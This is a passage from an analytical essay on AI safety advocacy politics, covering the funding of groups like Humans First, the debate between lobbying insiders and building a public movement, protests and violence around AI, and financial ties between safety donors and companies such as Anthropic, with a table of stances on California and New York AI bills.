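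The group's organisers then confirmed much of it. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist at Humans First, said in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that CAIS had incubated the group and lent it money to start. His answer was prompt and honest, but it came only after Schachtel had published. CAIS denied being an EA front and wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". CAIS had received more than $10.5 million from Coefficient Giving by early 2024.

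Schachtel has much less support for his claim that Humans First exists to censor speech. He infers this mainly from how other safety groups have defined harmful content, not from anything Humans First proposed. He also portrayed Allen as a recruit who provided conservative cover. Allen replied that he had worked on AI for years and had not been "head-hunted and stooged".

In April the group dropped its bipartisan structure, made Kremer its chair and announced that its progressives would form their own organisation. The Dossier treated the change as a confession. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right work in different ways, but Transformer judged that the criticism had played a significant part in the change. She also said that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not given to CAIS for several years. Even if both statements are true, her group owed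 money to a charity his foundation had supported. That summer she would not say how large the loan was, and the group did not respond when asked whether it had other funders.

People who attend Humans First's events may not know any of this. At a New Jersey protest against a data centre, held jointly with the group, few of the protesters who spoke to Transformer knew more about it than its name. The local organiser, Renee Spaziani, had joined the campaign after seeing a Facebook advert that Humans First does not appear to have paid for. Her neighbours' anger was real, and a national group with undisclosed finances was using it to build support. There is little sign that Humans First has gained any power from this. A source cited in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) said that nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. According to Spitfire News, the group's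 pledge to refuse money from "Big AI" also covers Anthropic, which would be unusual for a group working on Anthropic's behalf.

Irreplaceable, which launched on 28 August 2026 and wants a freeze on AI, has disclosed even less about its money. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* found that the group's website names an Education Fund and an Action Fund but no donors, and that the group offers organisers $2,000 a week to prepare walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Ornstein is a strategist at both Irreplaceable and CAIS, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated at CAIS. Irreplaceable may therefore be the progressive offshoot that Humans First promised in April.

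But Irreplaceable openly advertises its paid jobs and tells visitors that it is building a movement, so it does not pretend to be spontaneous. Its page for a protest on 20 October, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists partners such as Public Citizen, National Nurses United and the Women's March, which have their own members and histories. Critics can still fairly complain that students deciding whether to walk out could not learn who was paying the organisers.

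### Ordinary practice and the critics' own interests

Horizon's main defence is that Congress needs the help. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told Politico that offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum, as do our many donors".

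Horizon is also far from the only outside body that pays for congressional staff. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) do so too, and Venkatasubramanian compared the network to the one that the former Google chief Eric Schmidt had built. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay, through the AAAS, for AI fellows in Senate offices. Stretton's rule would bar those fellows from AI policy as well, and with more reason, since their sponsors stood to profit from the result. Horizon is therefore not unusual, but Skaggs's objection still applies, because it was a call for disclosure from everyone.

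The Centre for Effective Altruism has not offered a point-by-point rebuttal. Its chief, Robinson, told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that he sees the scrutiny as a chance to open up, according to the Khaleej Times. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thinks it is good that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. The lack of a leader makes central command less likely, but a few donors can still have a lot of influence when so many of the movement's organisations depend on their grants.

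Both sides also pay people to spread their message online. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on influencers who take money to warn about AI; Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn did not respond. On the industry's side, Obsolete reports that agents for Build American AI, a non-profit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and the industry watchdog Tyler Johnston connected the group to two X accounts that posed as opponents, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". "John Doomer" posted violent images of the kind that industry figures blame on safety campaigners. If that connection holds, this is plainer deception than anything yet found at Humans First, because it involves an invented opponent.

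Many of the critics have something to gain. Sacks is a technology investor who launched his own AI super PAC in 2026. His stance on regulation matched that of Leading the Future. According to Fortune (2025), that group started with $100 million and the backing of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen has also criticized Humans First. Schachtel is a policy adviser at the political group Innovation Council Action. Raji and Venkatasubramanian have no comparable financial stake, but they work on the present-day harms they want Congress to put first.

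Some of the reporters have ties to the other side. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which Transformer discloses in its article on Humans First. The Dossier reported that the Tarbell Center paid the salary of the NBC journalist who covered Humans First. These ties are a reason to be careful with both outlets' judgements, but their reporting on the CAIS loan deserves particular trust because it embarrassed a group that their backers had funded.

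## The dispute over whether to persuade insiders or the public

Some people who want strict AI laws dislike how quietly groups linked to effective altruism and the rationalist community have pursued them. Their complaint is mostly practical. They think access to officials no longer achieves much, and that only voters can make governments restrain such a rich industry. Others in the field reply that a public campaign would waste the trust experts have earned and lead to bad laws.

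Both sides tend to treat whom to persuade and what to tell them as a single choice. An advocate can talk to legislators about extinction, as the campaign group ControlAI does in Britain, or to a town meeting about electricity bills. Evidence that the public ignores talk of extinction doesn't show that legislators will ignore it too.

### Why many advocates preferred the inside game

For most of its history, the AI safety field worked through researchers, executives and the policymakers it already knew. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), which argues for a broader movement, explains why. Few people had heard of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and the public does not draft policy. Many advocates also feared that publicity would set off a race to build AGI. They could point to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*,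 which brought the danger of advanced AI to a wide readership in 2014 and helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, makes the fullest case against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). He opposes donors and safety groups building a movement on purpose, though he doesn't expect AI to stay out of mass politics. In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he discussed how even a little unemployment due to AI could upend national politics.

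Leicht believes the field has two assets, expert credibility and a public that already leans towards regulation, and that an organised movement would endanger both. He cites the Senate's 2025 vote on a federal moratorium on state AI laws, when Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn channelled popular opposition and 99 senators voted to strip the moratorium out. Leicht thinks the senators took the opposition seriously because it looked genuine. If safety donors had spent the previous year organising it, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the phone calls back to them. A politician who hears from 5,000 activists cares mainly about how many more people may quietly agree, and 5,000 people recruited by a donor are poor evidence of wider support. But the example also helps his opponents, since by his own account popular pressure moved the Senate.

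Leicht also doubts that a movement could change its demands fast enough. The rules that would reduce the risk depend on facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are and how much computing power goes into training a model rather than running it. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be defending an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because anyone can count road deaths, but AI campaigners have no comparable measure of the risk of extinction. He cites the Brexit campaign, which united people with very different motives behind one demand and, he says, could not easily have moved them to another. That example is doubtful, because Reform UK has since gathered many of the same voters around immigration.

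One answer to Leicht is that a movement only has to supply pressure. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an EA Forum post by a technology founder, proposes that the public make AI impossible for politicians to ignore while experts write rules that work. This would meet Leicht's objection if the movement's members accepted the experts' rules, but people who have marched for a pause may not.

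### When experts persuade governments

Research on expert influence gives some idea of when the inside game should succeed. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, used the concept of an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow. Nuclear strategists played this part in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Belfield takes from the political scientist Mai'a Cross five conditions that make such a community more persuasive. Some of them fit AI less well in 2026 than they did when he wrote:

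- **The issue is uncertain and salient.** AI is still uncertain, and far more politicians and voters now care about it.
- **The experts can reach decision-makers and understand them.** The Trump administration treats effective altruists as opponents, so those linked to the movement depend more on Congress and the states.
- **The field has "policy field coherence".** This means that respected numbers exist, that the issue involves technical systems, and that the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions. Evaluators can measure how well a model hacks, but nobody has measured the odds of extinction. Belfield thought a similar lack of data could hold back the campaign against autonomous weapons.
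- **The experts act early, or while officials still treat the matter as technical.** With super PACs spending on AI and the president posting about it, that phase is largely over.
- **The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals.** AI safety specialists disagree about a great deal, including whether to call for a pause.

Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought in 2020 that all five conditions broadly held. He also warned that the experts' window of influence might be shrinking as the terms of the debate became fixed and the issue became more political. By his test, the inside game was more likely to succeed when Coefficient Giving made its first large grants in Washington than it is now.

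The activism he studied was also highly visible. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed another against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and two months later the company announced that it would not renew it. Those employees had bargaining power because Google would have struggled to replace them, whereas a think-tank analyst who briefs a Senate office has no such power over the senator.

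### Complaints from within the field

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Nine thought the field relied too much on abstract theory, and eight thought it was too insular. Six said it could communicate better, including four who found some of the people speaking for it too extreme or strange. Three said it had underrated public opinion and government policy as routes to safety.

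Transformer cites these interviews to argue for a broader movement, but they support that argument only weakly. The complaint about theory concerned research and argument. Of the eight people who called the field insular, two wanted better relations with people who work on AI's present harms, two wanted more contact with universities, two wanted the field to learn from other disciplines, and two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. None of these complaints requires a mass movement to address. The interviews also included as many people who opposed campaigning for a pause as people who said the field had neglected the public and policy.

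McLean warns against reading much into the counts. He did not choose a representative sample, and a complaint from three people doesn't mean the other 14 rejected it. None of the respondents came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, although many of them criticised it. The interviews also took place before the Trump administration turned against AI regulation, which may have changed some minds about relying on officials.

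The individual answers are more useful than the totals. Ajeya Cotra criticised researchers, such as those at MIRI, who withheld results because they feared helping AI developers or feeding hype. She suspected that secret research was often weak because it had received so little outside criticism. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the field was too eager for power, since it raised large sums, sought influence in companies and governments, and favoured people who shared its worries for jobs and grants. He said outsiders cannot easily tell whether the field is driven by its stated motive or by a wish for power, because both lead to much the same conduct. This helps explain why accusations of hidden influence spread so easily, even where there is little evidence of a plot.

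Holly Elmore, another interviewee, went further and suspected that the insularity was deliberate. She recalled people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining. Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. She has described advocacy as a spectrum from inside to outside, with taking a job at an AI company near the inside end and confrontational protest near the outside end.

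Elmore's model was campaigning for farm animals. One group may welcome a meat company's investment in meat grown without animals while another attacks the same company on social media, and activists who break into farms at night make both look moderate. Companies concede more readily when refusing would bring something worse. In 2023 Elmore argued that almost no one in AI safety was applying pressure from outside, partly because few people would have listened before ChatGPT. She thinks protesters strengthen the insiders' position. Leicht thinks they would damage it, and this disagreement accounts for much of the dispute.

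Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, sides with Elmore. Its report *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a civic response that is small, concentrated in rich countries, and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) quotes the group's verdict that most advocacy has been "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". The group's article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) contrasts AI with climate change, where activists joined scattered local grievances into a global cause. For instance, after a facial-recognition error led Detroit police to wrongly arrest Robert Williams, a Black man, the anger stayed focused on facial recognition rather than AI in general. Because the group studies social movements, it was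 likely to recommend one, but its description of the field matches what many insiders told McLean.

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, expresses a similar view from outside both movements. In the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, she says that government policy work will fail "unless power is built from below".

Critics also object that some groups are missing from AI safety. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded The Frame, a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that he saw no way a solution could help people like him if they had no say in it. Few women work in the field, especially in technical roles, although surveys find that women are more worried about AI than men are. Alex McCoy, then head of the left-wing half of Humans First, said that organisers start with the people a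 problem hurts most because those people will fight hardest. He thought Congress would legislate on AI whatever safety advocates did, and that groups with organised voters behind them would shape the result.

Transformer adds that the field's quiet methods created a vacuum, which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals have since filled. This is overstated, at least about the lobbyists, since AI companies had billions of dollars at stake and would have lobbied anyway. But the scale of their lobbying does count against relying on access, because advocates who depend on meetings with ministers are competing where the industry is strongest. In Britain, AI companies and their allies have held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*.

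### Jobs, children and data centres as a way in

Advocates who turn to the public still have to decide what to talk about. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". McCoy and the founder who posted on the EA Forum also want to begin with harms that people already feel. Their argument runs roughly like this:

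1. An AI law that the industry opposes will pass and survive only if politicians fear losing votes over it.
2. People organise against harms that are close, specific and possible to stop, such as chatbots that hurt children or a data centre next door. They rarely organise against extinction.
3. Those harms and the risk of extinction have a common root, which is that a few companies build powerful systems without answering to the public.
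4. People who begin with a close harm can therefore come to support rules against extinction, and laws that begin with the close harm can grow to cover it.
5. So advocates who want rules against extinction should campaign on the closer harms first.

There is good evidence that local harms get people to act. More than 800 community groups in 49 American states oppose data-centre projects, and in 2025 such opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction, according to the EA Forum post. In an experiment with British adults, Social Change Lab found that extinction was the least mobilising of the harms it tested. The post also compares the 300 or so people at PauseAI's largest protest with the 1,800 who signed a petition that stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This comparison is less convincing, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through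 London.

It is much harder to show that people's concerns or laws will expand from close harms to extinction. The founder's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned against the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her, and the coroner attributed her death partly to such content. The resulting law went well beyond that harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But it still deals with harm that online services do to their users. Someone who opposes a data centre because of its water use will usually be satisfied if the company builds it in another county, where the company can still train the same model.

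Leicht objects that politicians could respond to public pressure with rules that please voters but do nothing about loss of control. Jobs, inequality and the environment are also more popular causes than loss of control, so people who join because of them may come to set the movement's direction, and safety donors would then be funding a campaign for other people's priorities. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the broader anti-AI groups would overwhelm the alliance with passionate but mistaken people, and cited data centres' water use as an issue on which the two sides can't agree.

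Transformer responds that extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so people who campaign on it have little to lose by joining a coalition with others. This argument is persuasive about public attention but less so about legislation. A small group of specialists can sometimes get an obscure clause into a bill, but it may lose that chance if a large coalition has to agree on every demand. Much would depend on whether the coalition let safety specialists write the sections that concern them.

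The choice of allies also affects which party listens. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another EA Forum post, proposes concern about concentrated power as common ground, and suggests meeting people in unions, churches and movements such as No Kings, which protests against Trump. A Transformer reader, responding to the case for a broad coalition, argued that a purely left-wing movement would never persuade a right-wing administration. The reader thought mass unemployment and extinction would both alarm populist conservatives if the risks were described in conservative terms. Felix de Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, wants to avoid what happened to climate policy in the United States, where one party's support helped turn the other against it.

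Leicht would use some of the same issues himself. He prefers small organisations that each speak for one constituency, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with a campaign for laws against child sexual abuse material. He expects such groups to face less guilt by association because they don't present themselves mainly as safety groups. Even so, the Stanford Review placed Encode in the effective altruist network in 2026 because of its donors.

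His warning about astroturfing has held up better, since Humans First was accused of it six months after he published the warning. He also feared that such accusations would discredit people who had organised on their own, but there is little sign of that among opponents of data centres, whose local groups more than doubled in number in the first three months of 2026.

### The turn towards the public

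PauseAI is the largest international group campaigning on extinction from AI, but its protests are still small. About 300 people came to the London march in February 2026, which the organisers called a major step forward. Elmore has said that people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". The march did reach some new people. Marchers interviewed for Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* hadn't been following Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had filled the headlines that week.

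The following month, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for a protest called Stop the AI Race. Most were white men, and some of their signs would have been hard for a passer-by to understand. Among other things, they demanded that chief executives commit to a pause if everyone else paused too. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the protest, had spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices in 2025 after deciding that a short, small demonstration would never pressure a company. The heads of several AI companies endorsed slower development that September, but the Hugging Face breach is a much better explanation for this than a protest of that size.

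ControlAI relies less on mobilising crowds. Gabriel Alfour, who originated its Direct Institutional Plan, explains the reasoning behind it in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026). He believes that most policymakers and ordinary people have never heard that superintelligent AI might cause extinction. He says policy organisations act as if they had to overcome resistance, and so worry too much about looking respectable. ControlAI's three-person team told British politicians about the danger directly and persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures.

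This is strong evidence that politicians will listen to blunt talk of extinction. It is weaker evidence of influence on law, because a backbencher risks little by making a public statement and Britain's AI bill has stalled. ControlAI's work with parliamentarians is also mostly an effort to persuade insiders, with a small staff seeking out people with power. It casts doubt on the belief that advocates must soften their message for officials, but provides little evidence about whether they need a mass movement.

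MIRI has changed more than any other group. For decades its leaders treated persuading the general public as a distraction. Then in September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers about superintelligent AI. Soares toured to promote it and spoke at the San Francisco protest, and in February 2026 he and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Leicht took the book's title as an early sign of how crude a movement's message would have to be, but Yudkowsky and Soares mean it literally. Yudkowsky had written in TIME in 2023 that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. That article first drew Sherman, who knew nothing about AI, into the cause.

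Singh's organisation tries to reach people who would never read such a book. Its eight-week Frame Fellowship trains creators to discuss AI safety on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and Trazzi was one of its fellows. The Philadelphia Inquirer described an event the fellowship held in Berkeley in spring 2026, where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on explaining AI catastrophe. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, was one of the speakers.

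Even a successful movement might be too slow. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined work in Parliament with growing popular support. That campaign took 20 years, from 1787 to 1807, to end the slave trade, and about three more decades to abolish slavery itself. Many people who now march against AI expect superintelligence well within 20 years.

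### Inflammatory language and violence

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired Sherman in 2025 as its director of public engagement. A little over two weeks later, it parted ways with him after clips surfaced of a podcast in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to march on the labs and set fire to them. He said this before taking the job, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. CAIS said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people who learned of the danger would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

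The episode is the kind of embarrassment Leicht predicts for any expert group that enters mass politics. It doesn't seem to have deterred CAIS, since senior staff there incorporated Humans First the following January.

Fears of violence grew in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had purportedly made. Reports described the activist as a senior member of Stop AI, a protest group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence.

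Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed AI executives' names and home addresses. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Within 48 hours police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over a shooting at the house, then released them while the investigation continued.

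None of this establishes what led to the attack. The 34 messages show that the suspect knew of PauseAI, but not that anyone there encouraged him. Transformer suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of experts raising the alarm before building a coalition that could turn anger into political action. Someone who distrusts popular movements could as easily blame the public warnings. Transformer points out that decades of climate activism did not lead to the violence against oil executives that one would expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. That is some evidence against blaming the warnings, but it doesn't establish why this suspect acted.

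Some Reddit and Instagram users cheered the attack, while people in AI safety quickly condemned it. The cheering suggests that some of the public's hostility is towards rich executives and has little to do with superintelligence. A broad coalition would have to work with people who feel that hostility without encouraging it.

Researchers who study protest call the more confrontational members of a movement its radical flank. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab says a radical flank can help a movement by drawing attention to its cause, or harm it by damaging the reputation of everyone involved, particularly if the radicals turn violent. Her group credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with making home insulation a much more prominent issue. It says the public disliked the roadblocks, but moderate organisations benefited from the issue's new prominence. Leicht accepts that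 radicals can help moderates, but only while the public can tell the two apart. He doubts that the public could do so in AI safety, where the same funders might support both. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, but it cannot vet everyone who posts on a public server.

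## The charge that they depend on the AI companies

People who fund or run AI safety groups often have close ties to the companies building the most powerful AI systems. Some donors own shares in those companies, Anthropic directly funds a campaign group, and many people in the field have worked at an AI company or have friends or relatives who work at one. According to Transformer, Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

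Critics on opposite sides object to these ties. David Sacks thinks the ties help Anthropic get rules that hurt its smaller rivals. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks they stop safety groups from asking for enough.

### Grants, board seats and shares

In 2017 Coefficient Giving directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, received a seat on OpenAI's board in return. The foundation said at the time that it expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and with Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. Critics who cite this conflict of interest are repeating what the foundation itself published, though disclosing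 the conflict didn't remove it.

The Amodeis left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, resigned from OpenAI's board, and his former employee Helen Toner took the seat. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Altman returned within days, after nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Toner lost her seat, which ended the board tie that began with the 2017 grant.

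Karnofsky later left the foundation and joined Anthropic. Daniela Amodei's holding in the company's prospectus includes her husband's options and stock units, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But all seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and each has only about 1.6% through their own shares, so Landau-Taylor's claim that the couple's household "controls Anthropic" goes too far.

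Three of the movements' biggest donors also invested in AI companies:

- **Jaan Tallinn** was an early investor in DeepMind, which Google later bought, and led Anthropic's first large funding round. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* named him among the early investors who stood to gain from its stock listing.
- **Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX** put $500 million into Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the proceeds as $884 million, but that was only the first of two sales, and the second raised about $450 million more. The money went towards repaying FTX's creditors, so this tie is over.
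- **Dustin Moskovitz** invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Cari Tuna transferred their stake to a non-profit so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson said, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They have not disclosed which non-profit.

Moskovitz's transfer addresses the concern about personal enrichment but leaves a conflict of interest that his critics rarely mention. If the non-profit funds the causes he supports, groups working on them will have more money when Anthropic's share price rises. A safety group that persuaded Congress to halt Anthropic's most profitable work could therefore reduce its own future funding.

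Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust now elects four of the company's seven directors. Landau-Taylor reports that Matheny left within months to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

### Careers, access to models and political money

From 2015, effective altruists invited the heads of AI companies to speak and recruit at EA Global, the movement's main conference series. The practice became contentious in 2022, when prominent people in the movement began to criticise the companies in public, but Landau-Taylor says it has not fully stopped. The movement's career-advice charity, 80,000 Hours, has also long listed safety jobs at AI companies. It reasons that someone will do those jobs, and that it is better if that person worries about catastrophe.

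Anthropic has more of these personal ties than any other company. Dario Amodei was a student in 2010 when he became the 43rd person to take the Giving What We Can pledge, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). His co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also taken it, as have Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon. Takvim counts at least 50 current and former employees who have taken the pledge, while Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, citing the Financial Times, says more than 60. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so pledge-takers make up roughly 1% of its staff at most. That share is small for a company that critics portray as an arm of effective altruism, but the pledge-takers include several of the people who run it.

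Groups that test AI systems also depend on the companies for access. METR, for example, can examine an unreleased model only if the model's developer agrees. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free computing credits from them. A developer that disliked METR's findings could still refuse access next time.

The newest tie is that an AI company now funds campaigners directly. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported a second gift of the same size in July. The two gifts make up 50% of the money Public First Action has reported raising if its $80 million total already included the second one, and 40% if it did not. Also in July, the Washington Examiner reported that Dario Amodei had personally given $1 million to a super PAC that favours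 AI regulation (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), co-founded Public First.

Until 2022, donors linked to the two movements funded AI companies, which gave the donors some influence over those companies. Since 2026, an AI company, Anthropic, has been funding the advocates instead. Public First would struggle to replace Anthropic's $40 million if the company objected to its plans, whereas OpenAI in 2017 was less dependent on these donors because it had other backers.

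### Three claims that critics run together

The mildest claim is that the ties soften criticism. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic, or has friends who work there, may judge it more kindly than a stranger would. If this is right, linked groups would criticise the companies they know best less than they criticise others for the same conduct, and would drop demands that those companies resist.

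Sacks and Marc Andreessen claim that the ties lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Andreessen had made a fuller version of the argument in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, using the economist Bruce Yandle's account of American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because the bans shut their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. Under this explanation, the advocates need not be corrupt or even know that they are helping the executives.

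The economics behind this argument are sound, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a large firm as for a small one. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 25% for a start-up with $20 million. If Andreessen is right, one would expect leading companies to support the laws that safety groups propose, and those laws to apply to small firms as well as large ones.

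Elmore and other advocates of a pause claim that ties to the AI companies weaken safety groups. She has argued that many effective altruist institutions avoid paying for public campaigns to pause AI because they fear losing their influence with the companies. A company can withdraw access whenever it chooses, so a group that depends on access can never push very hard. If so, companies will make concessions that hurt them little, fight measures that would hurt them a lot, and withdraw access when someone uses it against them.

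The claims about capture and weakness seem incompatible when made about the same company, because a company that wanted the laws these groups propose would have no reason to threaten the groups' access.

### How groups and companies lined up on legislation

Disputes over three state bills and a proposed federal ban on state AI laws provide a rough test of this charge. In the table, Anthropic counts as a patron of groups whose main donors invested in it, such as CAIS (Moskovitz) and Encode (Tallinn).

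| Measure | Linked groups | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Did groups oppose their patron? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | For. CAIS's lobbying arm and Encode co-sponsored it | Asked for major cuts, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Against | Against | Against | **Yes**, over how strong the bill should be |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | For. Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored it | For | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Against, through a trade group | Pushed back, then called it a positive step once it was law | No |
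| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | For, including Encode | Called it too broad in June, supported the amended version in December | Supported the amended version in December | Against, through trade groups | Against, through trade groups | **Partly**, before the amendments |
| Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Against, including ARI and Encode | Against | Had asked the White House for federal preemption | For | For | No |

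Three of the four companies fought SB 1047, which groups linked to these communities had helped to write, and the fourth, Anthropic, asked for it to be weakened. In July 2024 Anthropic objected to letting the state punish a developer for poor precautions before a catastrophe had happened, and to creating a new agency. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill, which Newsom later vetoed.

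SB 1047 is bad evidence for capture by the leading companies, because a company trying to write rules for its rivals would not lobby against those rules. The bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The start-up in the example above would be exempt. When Politico put the capture argument to Coefficient Giving in 2023, its spokesman Mike Levine replied that such rules would burden rich developers and help the start-ups exempt from them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian disagreed, arguing that any limit on who may work on risky AI would favour today's leaders.

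Venkatasubramanian's objection is stronger against licensing than against the laws in the table. A licence requires a new company to get an agency's permission before it can compete, and established companies can afford more lawyers and may know the officials. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, had a stronger objection to SB 1047. They feared liability for what other people did with their models. Companies that offered access only through their own servers could control that risk more easily.

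A narrower charge, against Anthropic alone, is stronger. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which required safety practices much like its own, and a company can gain when the law makes others adopt what it already does. But the gain was probably small, because OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks already and most start-ups were exempt. Complying also cost little. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

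That low cost also weakens supporters' common argument that Anthropic must be sincere because regulation costs it money. SB 53 costs the company almost nothing, so endorsing the bill proves little either way. Giving $40 million to Public First is a more expensive sign of sincerity, although a company worth about $1.5 trillion might spend that much on its reputation alone. The simplest account of all four companies' behaviour is that, like most industries facing regulation, they fought the costly bill and mostly accepted the cheap ones.

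Dan Hendrycks, the director of the safety group CAIS, had a smaller conflict of interest during the fight over SB 1047. He held shares in Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety. Critics said the bill would bring Gray Swan customers, since developers would have to show that their models were safe. Hendrycks gave up the shares in July 2024, before the legislature's final vote.

### Softness and weakness

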